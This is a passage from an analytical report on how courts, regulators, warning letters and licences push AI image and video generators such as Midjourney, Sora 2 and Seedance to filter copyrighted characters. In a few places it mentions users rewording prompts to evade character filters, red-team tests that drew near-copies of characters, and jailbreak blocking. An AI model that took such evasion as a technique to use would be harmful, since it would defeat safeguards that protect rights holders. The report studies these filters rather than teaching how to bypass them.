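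In July, Midjourney made its main attempt to narrow the case by asking Judge Kronstadt to reject the contributory infringement claim on the written pleadings alone. It relied on the Supreme Court's decision in Cox, which limits such claims to companies that induce infringement or offer a service tailored to it. The original complaint fits the older law better, because in it the plaintiffs accuse Midjourney of knowing about the infringement and failing to take "simple measures" against it. That phrase comes from the pre-Cox test, which favoured filters.

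In August the studios replied that they also accuse Midjourney of intentionally promoting infringement, a claim they say Cox still allows, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They can point to the Explore page, which displays other users' pictures of the characters beside the prompts that produced them. They also cite Reddit posts in which users share pictures of Minions and Deadpool. Midjourney answered on 25 August that the studios rely on the conduct of third parties and have shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, as summarised in MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). That objection seems fair for the Reddit posts but weaker for the Explore page, which Midjourney runs.

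The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors, and no court has yet ruled on whether Midjourney must filter. Granting the motion would remove only the contributory claim. The studios could still seek an injunction because they primarily plead direct infringement, with the secondary claims as an alternative in case the court decides that users make the copies.

### MiniMax and the advertising of characters

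On 16 September 2025 the studios sued a second company, the Chinese developer MiniMax, over its video generator Hailuo AI. The same law firm, Jenner & Block, filed all three cases. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", which could simply promise professional-looking video. The studios also complain about advertisements that showed famous characters. Avery Williams, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, said that other services can draw Spider-Man too but don't advertise it.

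Cox made that difference more important, so the studios have a stronger contributory claim against MiniMax than against Midjourney. Collecting from MiniMax may be harder because it is based in Shanghai, and enforcing a California judge's order to install a filter would require either the company's cooperation or pressure on its American business.

### A filter ordered in China

The Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a website to block Ultraman, a character from Japanese television, on 8 February 2024, sixteen months before Disney and Universal sued Midjourney. The plaintiff held the exclusive licence for the character in China. The website had a paid drawing feature that sent users' prompts to another company's model, and it produced images of Ultraman when the plaintiff requested them.

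The court held that the website had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character. It also found that the company had been careless, because it gave users no way to complain, did not warn them about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, required complaint channels and labels.

During the case the company began to block keywords, but the judges found that other words associated with Ultraman still produced him. They ordered the company to go further, until a user who entered Ultraman-related prompts in the normal way could no longer get a picture substantially similar to the protected works. The order sets the required result and lets the company choose which words to block. The phrase "in the normal way" presumably excuses the company when a user works hard to defeat the filter. It is less clear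 whether "Ultraman-related" covers a prompt for a silver giant with a glowing light on his chest. Such a prompt doesn't name Ultraman, but the findings of He and colleagues suggest that it might well produce him.

The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model. That is a practical reason to use filters as a remedy, since a website that rents someone else's model can't change what the model has learned but can check what its users type and what they receive.

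The plaintiff had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, about $1,400. A profitable service might rationally pay such a small sum and carry on as before. The order to filter was worth much more to the plaintiff than the damages, and it was also more expensive for the company, which must keep the filter working.

A second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, involved a platform where users uploaded pictures of a character to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts a model to draw a particular subject. Other users could then generate Ultraman with the add-on. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped its users infringe, and ordered it to stop the infringement and pay 30,000 yuan. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024. The courts took into account that Ultraman was famous, that the platform made money from the service, and that it could have taken steps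 against such obvious infringement.

The Guangzhou court found that the website infringed directly, although the model belonged to someone else. In Hangzhou, the platform was liable only for failing to take reasonable care, because its users supplied the pictures. Midjourney would prefer to be treated like the Hangzhou platform, but its users can get a picture of Darth Vader without supplying one, which makes it more like the Guangzhou website. Neither decision binds American courts or other Chinese courts.

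### A guardrail agreed for song lyrics

In the American example, which involves text, the music publisher Concord and others sued Anthropic in October 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way, covering both Claude's outputs and Anthropic's training. The two sides reached an agreement on the outputs, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025.

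Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly and tell them whether and how it will fix the problem. They can take any remaining disagreement to the judge. Anthropic did not admit liability. In March 2025 the judge refused the part of the requested injunction that concerned training, so the publishers got only the guardrails at that stage.

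Measuring future guardrails against the existing ones spared the parties from deciding how good a filter must be, a question the Guangzhou court had to answer. But if the guardrails missed one lyric in ten when the parties signed, Anthropic could go on missing one in ten without breaking its promise to maintain them. The publishers evidently thought the existing guardrails were good enough to use as a baseline.

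Disney could not copy this agreement as it stands. According to the studios, Midjourney has no copyright guardrail to maintain, so the parties would first have to agree on one. Lyrics are also far easier to check than images. A program can count how many words in Claude's answer match the published lyrics, but no similar count is possible for a new picture of Elsa. The notice procedure would still work well for images, because it lets a rights holder report a type of failure, such as a phrase that reliably produces Elsa, instead of a single picture.

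### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help them show they meet this and other duties. The Code can apply to image generators because the Commission's guidelines classify sufficiently large text-to-image and text-to-video models as general-purpose.

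Most of the Code's copyright chapter covers the collection of training data, including respect for websites' opt-outs, but one measure covers outputs. Developers who sign the Code promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Both promises apply whether the developer runs the model itself or supplies it to another company. For open-source models, developers can meet the second promise by warning users against infringing uses in the documentation. Under the chapter, developers should also provide a contact point where rights holders can complain.

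"Appropriate" is as vague here as in Disney's complaint, and the Code sets no maximum failure rate. The promise also covers only the reproduction of training content. If Alkhatib and colleagues are right that CommonCanvas drew SpongeBob by generalising beyond its data, a developer could argue that the promise does not cover such a picture, though SpongeBob's owner would object to it however the model had learned to draw him.

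OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not accept the Code's copyright commitments. Midjourney was not on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

The Code is still voluntary in late 2026, but since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act requires a copyright policy but does not mention output filters, so the Commission would find it easier to question a signatory about a weak filter than to fine a non-signatory for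 having none.

### Intellectual property in Chinese security standards

Chinese regulators treat infringement as one of many kinds of unsafe content. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued basic security requirements for generative AI services offered to the public, and a national standard based on them took effect on 1 November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination. The third covers commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property and leaking trade secrets. The fourth includes violations of likeness rights, privacy and reputation. The fifth covers unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

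A service must therefore consider copyright in the same assessment as political speech, but it faces fewer specific requirements for copyright. The document calls for a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords that must cover the political and discrimination groups, with at least 200 keywords for each political risk and 100 for each discrimination risk. It sets no minimum for intellectual property. It also requires a set of questions that the service must refuse at least 95% of the time, and these only need to cover the same two groups.

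Intellectual property does count in a broader test of the service's answers. The developer must assemble at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. If only 20 of 2,000 questions cover intellectual property, they make up 1% of the set, so a service could fail all of them and still pass.

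## Warning letters and what changed after them: Sora 2 and Seedance

After loud complaints from Hollywood, OpenAI and ByteDance both began to block famous characters in their video generators without a court order. OpenAI did so about a week after it released Sora 2 in September 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, did so about six weeks after it released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026.

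A studio often begins with a cease-and-desist letter, which costs far less than a lawsuit. The letter demands that the recipient stop the alleged infringement and usually threatens to sue. The recipient doesn't have to obey, but if it carries on, the studio can more easily prove that the infringement was wilful and claim higher damages.

A company that changes its product after a warning letter may have had other reasons. It may have already planned the change, wanted to end bad publicity, or feared a lawsuit it expected even without the letter. The dates rule out some explanations. The company's own account helps a little, although a company that is backing down would prefer to say it had planned the change. The range of content it blocked is often more informative. If the company blocked only the characters named in the letter, the letter was very probably the cause, but a much wider block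 could have several causes.

### Disney's letters to Character.AI and Google

Character.AI runs chatbots, not an image generator. Users create most of the chatbots, often as fictional characters. In the second half of September 2025, Disney told the company to stop using Disney characters. TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use* quotes Disney's accusation that Character.AI chose to "systematically reproduce, monetize and exploit" copyrighted and trademarked characters.

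According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), besides money, Disney was concerned about long-term damage to its brand. It cited a report by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found "grooming and sexual exploitation" by chatbots on the service. Disney was therefore using copyright against behaviour that a safety restriction would normally address. But it could demand the removal only of chatbots that used its characters, not of those that behaved the same way under invented names.

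Synnistry's *What Disney's Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI* reports that Character.AI removed the characters Disney had flagged. Elsa, Darth Vader and Mickey Mouse disappeared, while Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still there in early October. If that is accurate, the letter was almost certainly the cause, because a company worried mainly about publicity over child safety would have had no reason to drop Elsa and keep Hannah Montana. Character.AI said that it acts quickly on removal requests and that its catalogue is huge and mostly made by users, so it may not have reached the remaining characters yet.

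Disney wrote to Google in December 2025, and Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters soon afterwards (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Here too, the letter is enough to explain the removals, because the notice-and-takedown rules gave Google a routine legal reason to comply. Deleting a finished video doesn't change the generator that made it, so the removals are not evidence that Google added a copyright filter. Disney was also about to license some of its characters to OpenAI, which gave it a new reason that month to keep them off rival services.

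### Sora 2 and the opt-out rule

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing videos. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes an opt-in rule for people, under which Sora would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent and individuals could decide who used their likeness. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers* explains that characters were subject to an opt-out rule, so owners who didn't want Sora to use their work had to contact OpenAI.

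Copyright law ordinarily requires people to get permission before using a work, but OpenAI's rule allowed use unless the copyright holder objected. A large studio could at least send OpenAI a list of its characters, but the creator of a small webcomic might not have known the rule existed.

Users quickly filled the app with videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario. In one, SpongeBob gave a speech as a dictator, and in others OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threw Pikachus on a grill. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. Legal experts predicted lawsuits if OpenAI kept the rule, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that the company was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

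On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that OpenAI would soon give rights holders more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". They could set conditions for how users depicted a character or forbid depictions of it. OpenAI would also try to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to be used. Altman warned that some videos would get past the block and that it would take several attempts to make the system work well.

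With the words "similar to," Altman left open what would happen to a character whose owner never replied. Under a true opt-in rule, Sora would refuse every protected character until its owner agreed. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to apply the same standard to everyone and let rights holders decide, which fits either an opt-in rule or an opt-out rule with better controls.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade association of the major Hollywood studios, responded on 6 October. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman, Charles Rivkin, singled out the word "soon" and demanded immediate action. He also insisted that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. That objection applies to any system that starts blocking only after an owner acts, however good its controls are.

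By 8 October Sora was refusing a wide range of prompts, including some for characters in the public domain. When a reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app replied that the content "may violate our guardrails concerning similarity to third-party content". 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that users were complaining they could hardly generate anything.

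Japanese rights holders also objected. Gizmodo's *Disney Sends ByteDance an AI Trophy* mentions a request OpenAI received from Japan over Sora 2. On 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy body whose members include Studio Ghibli, wrote to OpenAI on behalf of Japanese publishers and studios. It asked OpenAI to stop training on their works without permission and to respond properly to complaints about Sora's videos. It also argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and doesn't let a company escape liability by honouring objections later. Even a perfectly run opt-out would therefore not satisfy the association, and a copyright filter can't meet its request about training.

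### Why OpenAI changed the rule

The public statements came too late to explain Altman's promise. The MPA published its statement three days after he made it, and the Japanese association wrote almost three weeks after the refusals began. The MPA's statement may have hurried OpenAI, since users were reporting refusals two days after it came out. But OpenAI could hardly have built a character filter from nothing in those two days, or even in the five days after Altman's post. It presumably had a filter at launch, because it needed some way to block characters whose owners opted out. In October, it probably mainly had to apply that filter to far more characters.

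Private complaints may have mattered more. Altman wrote that OpenAI was hearing from many rights holders, whom he described as "very excited" about "interactive fan fiction" and wanting only a say in how it worked. That description was generous, since agencies were telling clients to opt out that week. Some of the messages may have been legal threats, but Altman doesn't mention any in his post.

He did write that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before the launch, which shows that the company foresaw the problem. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had planned the new rule, because a company that expected to abandon its opt-out within a week would have had little reason to introduce one. A less flattering possibility is that OpenAI planned both the permissive launch and the retreat. Warner Bros. later called this a familiar pattern among AI companies, which in its view infringe copyright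 for the marketing value and then add safeguards when legal pressure builds. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) comments that OpenAI has done this more than once. The dates fit this explanation, but they would also fit if OpenAI had misjudged how people would react, and only internal documents could show which is right.

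The breadth of the refusals makes it less likely that any single letter caused them. No film studio owns the Dracula of Bram Stoker's 1897 novel, so a filter that refuses him probably blocks anything that resembles a known character, or blocks famous names as a precaution. A company would use such a filter if it feared lawsuits from owners it couldn't identify in advance.

OpenAI also stood to gain from the new rule, because it couldn't sell users a studio's permission and share the proceeds with the studio while anyone could use the characters without permission. The revenue-sharing plan in the same post depended on the rule, and OpenAI signed its licence with Disney two months later. It announced Sora's closure in March 2026. Fear of lawsuits and hope of licences together explain the change better than a warning letter does.

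### The letters about Seedance 2.0

The dispute over Seedance began with a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted it on 11 February 2026 and said he had made it from a two-line prompt. The video mainly raised a question of likeness rights, but other users soon made new endings for *Game of Thrones* and fights between Thanos and Superman, which raised copyright questions.

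ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. The MPA condemned it the same day, and Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next. In the letter, David Singer, who also leads the studios' case against Midjourney, accused ByteDance of supplying Seedance with "a pirated library" of Disney's characters. His examples included Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu from *Star Wars* and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*. Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent their own letters within a week.

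On 16 February, ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards", according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). In the same statement, the company described the problem as unauthorised use "by users", which is also Midjourney's position. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted that ByteDance did not explain what it would change.

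The MPA rejected that description on 20 February in its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. In the letter, as quoted in Davies' *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, the MPA replied that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it without guardrails, and reproduced and distributed the infringing videos. It called the infringement "a feature, not a bug". According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing the specific steps it had taken.

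### A delayed release outside China

ByteDance had planned to start selling Seedance 2.0 outside China in mid-March. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reports that businesses would have had access through BytePlus, ByteDance's cloud platform, and consumers through an app. On 14 March *The Information* reported that ByteDance had paused the launch because of the copyright disputes. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the pause with its own sources two days later. CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026) reports that ByteDance's engineers were meanwhile adding safeguards against further infringement.

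The pause was short. By 25 March, paying users of CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, could use Seedance 2.0 in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists further releases in Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, in parts of Europe on 28 March, in Japan on 31 March and in the United States on 7 April.

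CapCut announced three safeguards with the release. Users could no longer make videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. CapCut would block the unauthorised generation of intellectual property, and improve the block through its own monitoring, users' reports and work with rights holders. It would put an invisible watermark in each video so that it could recognise the video elsewhere, even after someone had altered it. An outside company had helped test the model by trying to make it produce output it shouldn't. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions tests in which inventive prompts still produced near-copies of characters and people, but gives no figures.

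OpenAI and ByteDance promised changes almost equally fast, but ByteDance took much longer to announce a working filter. The table shows the number of days since each launch.

| Event | Sora 2 (30 September 2025) | Seedance 2.0 (12 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MPA's first public statement | day 6 | day 0 |
| First promise of a change | day 3 | day 4 |
| Character filter in use or announced | day 8 | day 41, for CapCut |
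| Available in the United States | day 0 | day 54 |

The difference is partly due to how the companies released their products. Sora was already available to Americans when the complaints began, so OpenAI's legal risk in the United States grew every day it went without a filter. ByteDance could limit its risk by keeping Seedance out of the American market while its engineers worked.

### Whether the letters moved ByteDance

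The evidence that letters caused a change is stronger for Seedance than for Sora. Disney wrote three days before ByteDance's promise, and the MPA's letter came before the delay, the safeguards and the American release. ByteDance also postponed a launch it had already scheduled. If the company had been planning to add a character filter before selling abroad, it would presumably have set a later date.

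The letters were also credible threats, because Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery were already suing MiniMax. A cease-and-desist letter works mainly by making a lawsuit seem likely, so fear of a lawsuit is hardly a rival explanation here.

Political pressure is a more serious alternative explanation. Two American senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, told ByteDance to shut Seedance 2.0 down and dismissed its promises as "a delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, published by Blackburn's office. ByteDance had just moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture after years of threats to ban the app, so it had good reason to avoid another fight in Washington. This could help explain why the United States came last among the releases for which CapCut gave dates. But an official inquiry alone was evidently not enough to keep Seedance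 out of a country for long. Japan had opened one into videos of anime characters, and CapCut still released the model there a week earlier than in the United States.

The restriction on real faces and the block on characters probably had different causes. A studio can demand that ByteDance block Darth Vader, but it doesn't own the faces of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, and the face restriction went well beyond the characters in Disney's letter. ByteDance more likely adopted it because of the fight video and the protests from actors. The character block is much closer to what the studios had asked for. But CapCut described it as covering intellectual property in general and published no list that would show whether it protects the studios that sent letters better than those that didn't.

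The Supreme Court's Cox decision on 25 March, just as CapCut was extending the release, made warning letters much less useful for proving contributory infringement. ByteDance nevertheless kept its safeguards when it released the model in the United States, and was still discussing them with the MPA months later. The weaker contributory claim may have mattered little to ByteDance, since the MPA was accusing it of direct infringement.

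### The July models and the August memorandum

On 31 July 2026 ByteDance introduced two models, Seedance 2.5 for video and Seedream 5.0 Pro for images. Seedance 2.5 can make clips up to 30 seconds long, twice what CapCut offered with the previous version. It also accepts far more source material. According to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), a user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for a single video. This makes filtering harder, because a user can upload a picture of Darth Vader instead of naming or describing him.

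CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) describes the character block in almost the same terms as in the spring, as technology to stop unauthorised generation, supported by monitoring, reports and work with rights holders. Outsiders can't tell from this description whether the July filter was better. CapCut planned to release Seedance 2.5 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America, but not in the United States, where it did offer the image model Seedream 5.0 Pro. It gave no reason for the omission. Copyright is a possible reason, but it doesn't easily explain why CapCut would offer the image model there and not the video model, since both can draw Darth Vader.

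ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. It covers ByteDance's image and video models, including Seedance and Seedream, wherever TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut or the video-making app Dreamina offers them. The two sides call it a shared framework for maintaining strong guardrails and have agreed to keep working together as the technology changes. They have made very little else about its content public.

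ByteDance and the MPA have not disclosed the specific safeguards, so outsiders can't check how many pictures of a character may get through, how quickly ByteDance must fix a failure, or what happens if it doesn't. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* warns that ByteDance could quietly loosen guardrails that outsiders can't assess. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers was much more open about such matters. Memorandums of understanding are often not legally binding, and neither side has said whether this one is.

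The memorandum came more than two weeks after the new models, so it did not produce the July safeguards and mostly recorded what the two sides had already worked out. In a statement reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), Rivkin credits several months of "constructive engagement" with getting guardrails into Seedance and Seedream. The talks reportedly began shortly after the February letter. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, also thanked the MPA for its engagement. These statements are the most direct public evidence that the letter led to changes, but both men had reason to tell the story that way. Rivkin could show his members a success, and Rogovin could present ByteDance as a willing partner.

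ByteDance has a commercial reason to want that reputation, because it hopes to sell to filmmakers. In October it gave 20 studios and directors access to a high-resolution version of Seedance 2.5, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K*. A film company is unlikely to adopt a tool that its trade association denounces.

Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, describes the memorandum as a framework for how the models can draw on existing films and programmes, which makes it sound like a permission. The Next Web says that it is not a licence and that the studios are not obviously being paid. The MPA had complained in February about both Seedance's videos and its training, and The Next Web reads the memorandum as a response to the first complaint far more than the second.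 Blocking Darth Vader now does not address any copies that ByteDance made to train the model. The studios, not the MPA, own the films, so a studio could still sue over those copies unless it has separately agreed not to.

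## Licences, indemnities and the rules they attach

A licence can end a refusal because it gives permission to draw a character such as Darth Vader, which the memorandum between ByteDance and the MPA did not do. But owners usually attach conditions, and to meet them a developer may have to refuse scenes it would otherwise allow. Other contracts deal with safeguards directly. A software company may promise to pay its customers' copyright damages only if they keep certain safeguards on, and a developer that lets people download its model may require them to run a filter.

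### The Disney and OpenAI agreement

On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced that Sora's users would be able to make videos of Disney characters. Sora had refused many such requests since OpenAI tightened its rules in October. The National's *What Disney and OpenAI's Sora deal means for Mickey Mouse* (2025) reports that a request for Mickey Mouse produced a warning about third-party content, though some users got past the block by rewording their prompts.

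The joint announcement (OpenAI, 2025) describes a three-year licence for over 200 characters from Disney and its Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars brands, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. The licence covered only "animated, masked and creature characters". Users could put the characters in short Sora videos or in still pictures from ChatGPT Images, and Disney would stream a selection of the videos on Disney+. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have paid for the licence entirely in warrants.

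The agreement excluded "any talent likenesses or voices". Disney owns Han Solo but not Harrison Ford's face, so the announcement lists Marvel and Star Wars characters in "animated or illustrated versions". A filter would have had to allow a cartoon Han Solo and block a photorealistic one, and it isn't obvious whether it should allow a cartoon that closely resembles Ford. Cherlow and Shraga (2026) raise the same problem in *From Template to Cautionary Tale* for a generated voice that sounds close to a well-known actor's.

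Accounts differ on whether OpenAI could train on Disney's films. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the deal as permission to train Sora. Cherlow and Shraga write that the deal explicitly ruled out training. Their account is more plausible, because Disney was suing Midjourney over training at the time. Sora could evidently generate some of the characters already, since users who got past the block were able to make videos of them. OpenAI would therefore have had to change its filter more than its model to carry out the licence.

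Matthew Sag, the law professor who named the Snoopy problem, also thinks such deals cover outputs and not training. *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes his view that AI companies must either filter aggressively or make deals with rights holders. OpenAI would have had to do both, because a licence for Darth Vader doesn't cover Batman or Mario, and OpenAI would still have had to police what users did with Darth Vader.

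In the announcement, the companies committed to "maintaining robust controls to prevent the generation of illegal or harmful content". The same sentence also covers the rights of content owners and people's control over their own voice and likeness. OpenAI also promised "age-appropriate policies and other reasonable controls across the service". These are promises to maintain or continue existing work, and OpenAI could have kept most of them without adding any safety restrictions.

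The deal also gave Disney a reason to insist that other AI companies refuse requests for its characters. According to Cherlow and Shraga, OpenAI was to be the only AI company with rights to the characters for the first year. They add that Google received a warning letter from Disney that same week and soon introduced guardrails against generating pictures of the characters, which goes further than the video deletions mentioned in other reports. If the plan had gone ahead, Sora could have generated Darth Vader for a user while Google's Gemini might have refused the same prompt.

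### What the cancelled deal can show

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, the company was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on other products, and downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. The Disney deal ended with Sora, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that no money had changed hands. The companies also dropped the part of the licence that covered still pictures in ChatGPT, even though those didn't depend on Sora.

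Disney's characters had not yet reached users, but the launch was hardly late, since the announced start was only "early 2026". Cherlow and Shraga suggest that the wait may be instructive, because the companies had to work out guardrails for brand protection, training data and enforcement. They may be right, but the companies also still had to negotiate the final contracts, which Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* says they never completed.

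A dispute over the rules for Disney's characters probably didn't end the deal. Disney was reportedly blindsided by Sora's closure, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, and OpenAI had published a guide to using Sora safely the day before. Disney thanked OpenAI for the collaboration and said it would keep working with AI platforms.

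The deal is therefore decent evidence, at least in outline, of what a powerful studio asks for and what a developer will accept. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have enforced the terms, because no user ever tried to break them. Other studios may also struggle to get a similar deal. Cherlow and Shraga point out that Disney owns most of its animated characters outright, while a rival may need consent from an actor whose face made the character famous, or from the estate of the author who invented it.

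### Brand-safety terms

Under a brand-safety term, an owner allows a character but bars it from certain scenes, such as sexual, violent or drug-related ones. Axios' *Disney comes to Sora* (2025) describes a "voluminous brand appendix" of uses that Disney wouldn't want, and a joint committee to monitor users' output for them. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* cites a *New York Times* report that sex, drugs, alcohol and meetings with other companies' characters were off-limits. Cherlow and Shraga expected Disney also to object to violent themes and political messages, and perhaps to the ageing or death of characters who never grow old.

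Swapping the Disney character for an invented one shows whom such a rule protects. If the developer would still refuse the picture, it already has a safety restriction and the brand-safety term adds little. If the developer would allow the picture, the term protects the brand. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the usual rules of commercial generators.

| Scene with a Disney character | Basis for the rule | Same scene with an invented character |
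|---|---|---|
| Sexual scene, child character | press report | refused |
| Sexual scene, adult character | press report | depends on the service |
| Drinking beer | press report | usually allowed |
| Supporting a political candidate | lawyers' expectation | usually allowed |
| Dying of old age | lawyers' expectation | allowed |

The licence rule that most clearly matches a safety restriction is the ban on sexual scenes with child characters. For adult characters, licence rules and safety rules were diverging. Fast Company (2025) notes that Sam Altman wanted to allow erotic interactions for verified adults and loosen OpenAI's restrictions generally, while the company would presumably have to tighten them for Disney's characters. If OpenAI had extended its policy on erotic interactions to images, an adult could have requested a sexual image of an invented princess but not of Cinderella.

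Drugs and alcohol are a mixed case. Small children like Mickey Mouse, so a video of him taking drugs might influence them more than a video of a stranger doing so. That argument is about the audience, so it would apply equally to a popular cartoon mouse that Disney didn't own. Violence is harder to write a rule for, because Thanos and Darth Vader are both mass murderers. A flat ban would rule out most of what they do, so Disney would probably have needed different limits for different characters.

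A brand-safety term can also go further than copyright law. A drawing of Mickey Mouse at a political rally might be lawful parody, but a developer can agree by contract to refuse it. The user who wanted the drawing has no say in that contract. Cherlow and Shraga wonder whether Disney might limit or promote certain fan videos shortly before a related film comes out, which would tie the rules to a release date in a way that safety restrictions normally aren't.

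Brand-safety terms offer people only narrow protection. Disney would have had a strong motive to report a sexual video of Elsa, and could have done so through a committee. But this would have helped a woman whose former partner made a fake nude of her only if the image also included Elsa.

A licence can also restrict where generated pictures may appear. Cherlow and Shraga describe music deals from 2025 in which record labels license their recordings for use inside a "walled garden", a closed service where the licensor controls access and distribution. A filter's mistakes matter less there because fewer of them reach the public. A walled garden would have suited Sora badly, since the announcement promised videos that fans could share.

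### Indemnities

A business that puts a generated picture in an advertisement can infringe copyright without knowing it, so many businesses hesitate to use generators. Microsoft offers an indemnity, a promise to cover legal costs and damages, to businesses that build products with OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft will cover these costs if a customer is sued for copyright infringement over what the service generates, but only if the customer has put the required guardrails in place.

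Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets two conditions for nearly all customers who can adjust the safeguards themselves. The customer's product must include a metaprompt, a standing instruction to the model, to prevent copyright infringement. The customer must also test the product for output that reproduces other people's material and deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction", though Microsoft puts no number on "significant". The customer must keep a report of the tests and give it to Microsoft if somebody sues.

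Further conditions depend on what the product generates:

- For text, the customer must keep on a filter that blocks known protected material.
- For computer code, the filter may merely flag a match, as long as the customer then follows the licence it cites.
- For text and code alike, the customer must also block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards.
- For images, Microsoft lists "no additional requirements".

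This is backwards if the aim is to cover the greatest risk, since pictures infringe more easily than text. A likely reason is that Microsoft had no equivalent image filter for customers to switch on. Shao writes in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (2024) that the feature specifically targets language model output. Image products therefore depend on the metaprompt and the customer's own tests. The metaprompt is probably weak protection against a prompt such as "videogame, plumber".

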